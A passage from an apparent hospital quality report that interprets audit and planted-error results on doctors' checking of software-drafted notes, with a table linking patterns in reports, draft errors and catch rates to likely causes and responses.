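Chance could just about explain the audit's result, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall in detection runs from about zero to 43 percentage points. The planted errors make chance a much less likely explanation, because detection of them fell by 21 points, with an interval from about 7 to 35. Doctors reported 10% of the errors they noticed in the first quarter and 8% in the third, so their willingness to report has hardly changed. A shorter form would not help doctors notice more errors, but showing them the transcript next to each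 dose might.

Other combinations call for different responses:

| Reports | Errors in drafts | Share doctors catch | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Steady | The software has improved | Keep monitoring |
| Fall | Steady | Fall | Doctors check less carefully | Raise an alarm and find out why |
| Fall | Steady | Steady | Doctors have stopped reporting | Shorten the form and reply to reporters |
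| Steady | Rise | Fall | The software is getting worse and doctors are missing it | Raise an urgent alarm and consider restoring the old version |
| Rise | Steady | Steady | Reporting has become easier or more popular | Set a new baseline |

The fourth combination is the most dangerous because the number of reports doesn't change. If the error rate doubles while the share of errors that doctors catch falls by half, they will notice as many errors as before and probably send as many reports. Only the audit and the planted errors would reveal the change.

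If the only change is a rise in unedited notes, the hospital should audit more notes rather than raise an alarm. A wrong dose in a signed note is urgent regardless of the other figures. Staff should correct that patient's record the same day and search other notes for the same mistake. The hospital should also double its audit for the first month after every software update, because doctors will still be checking notes as closely as the old version required.
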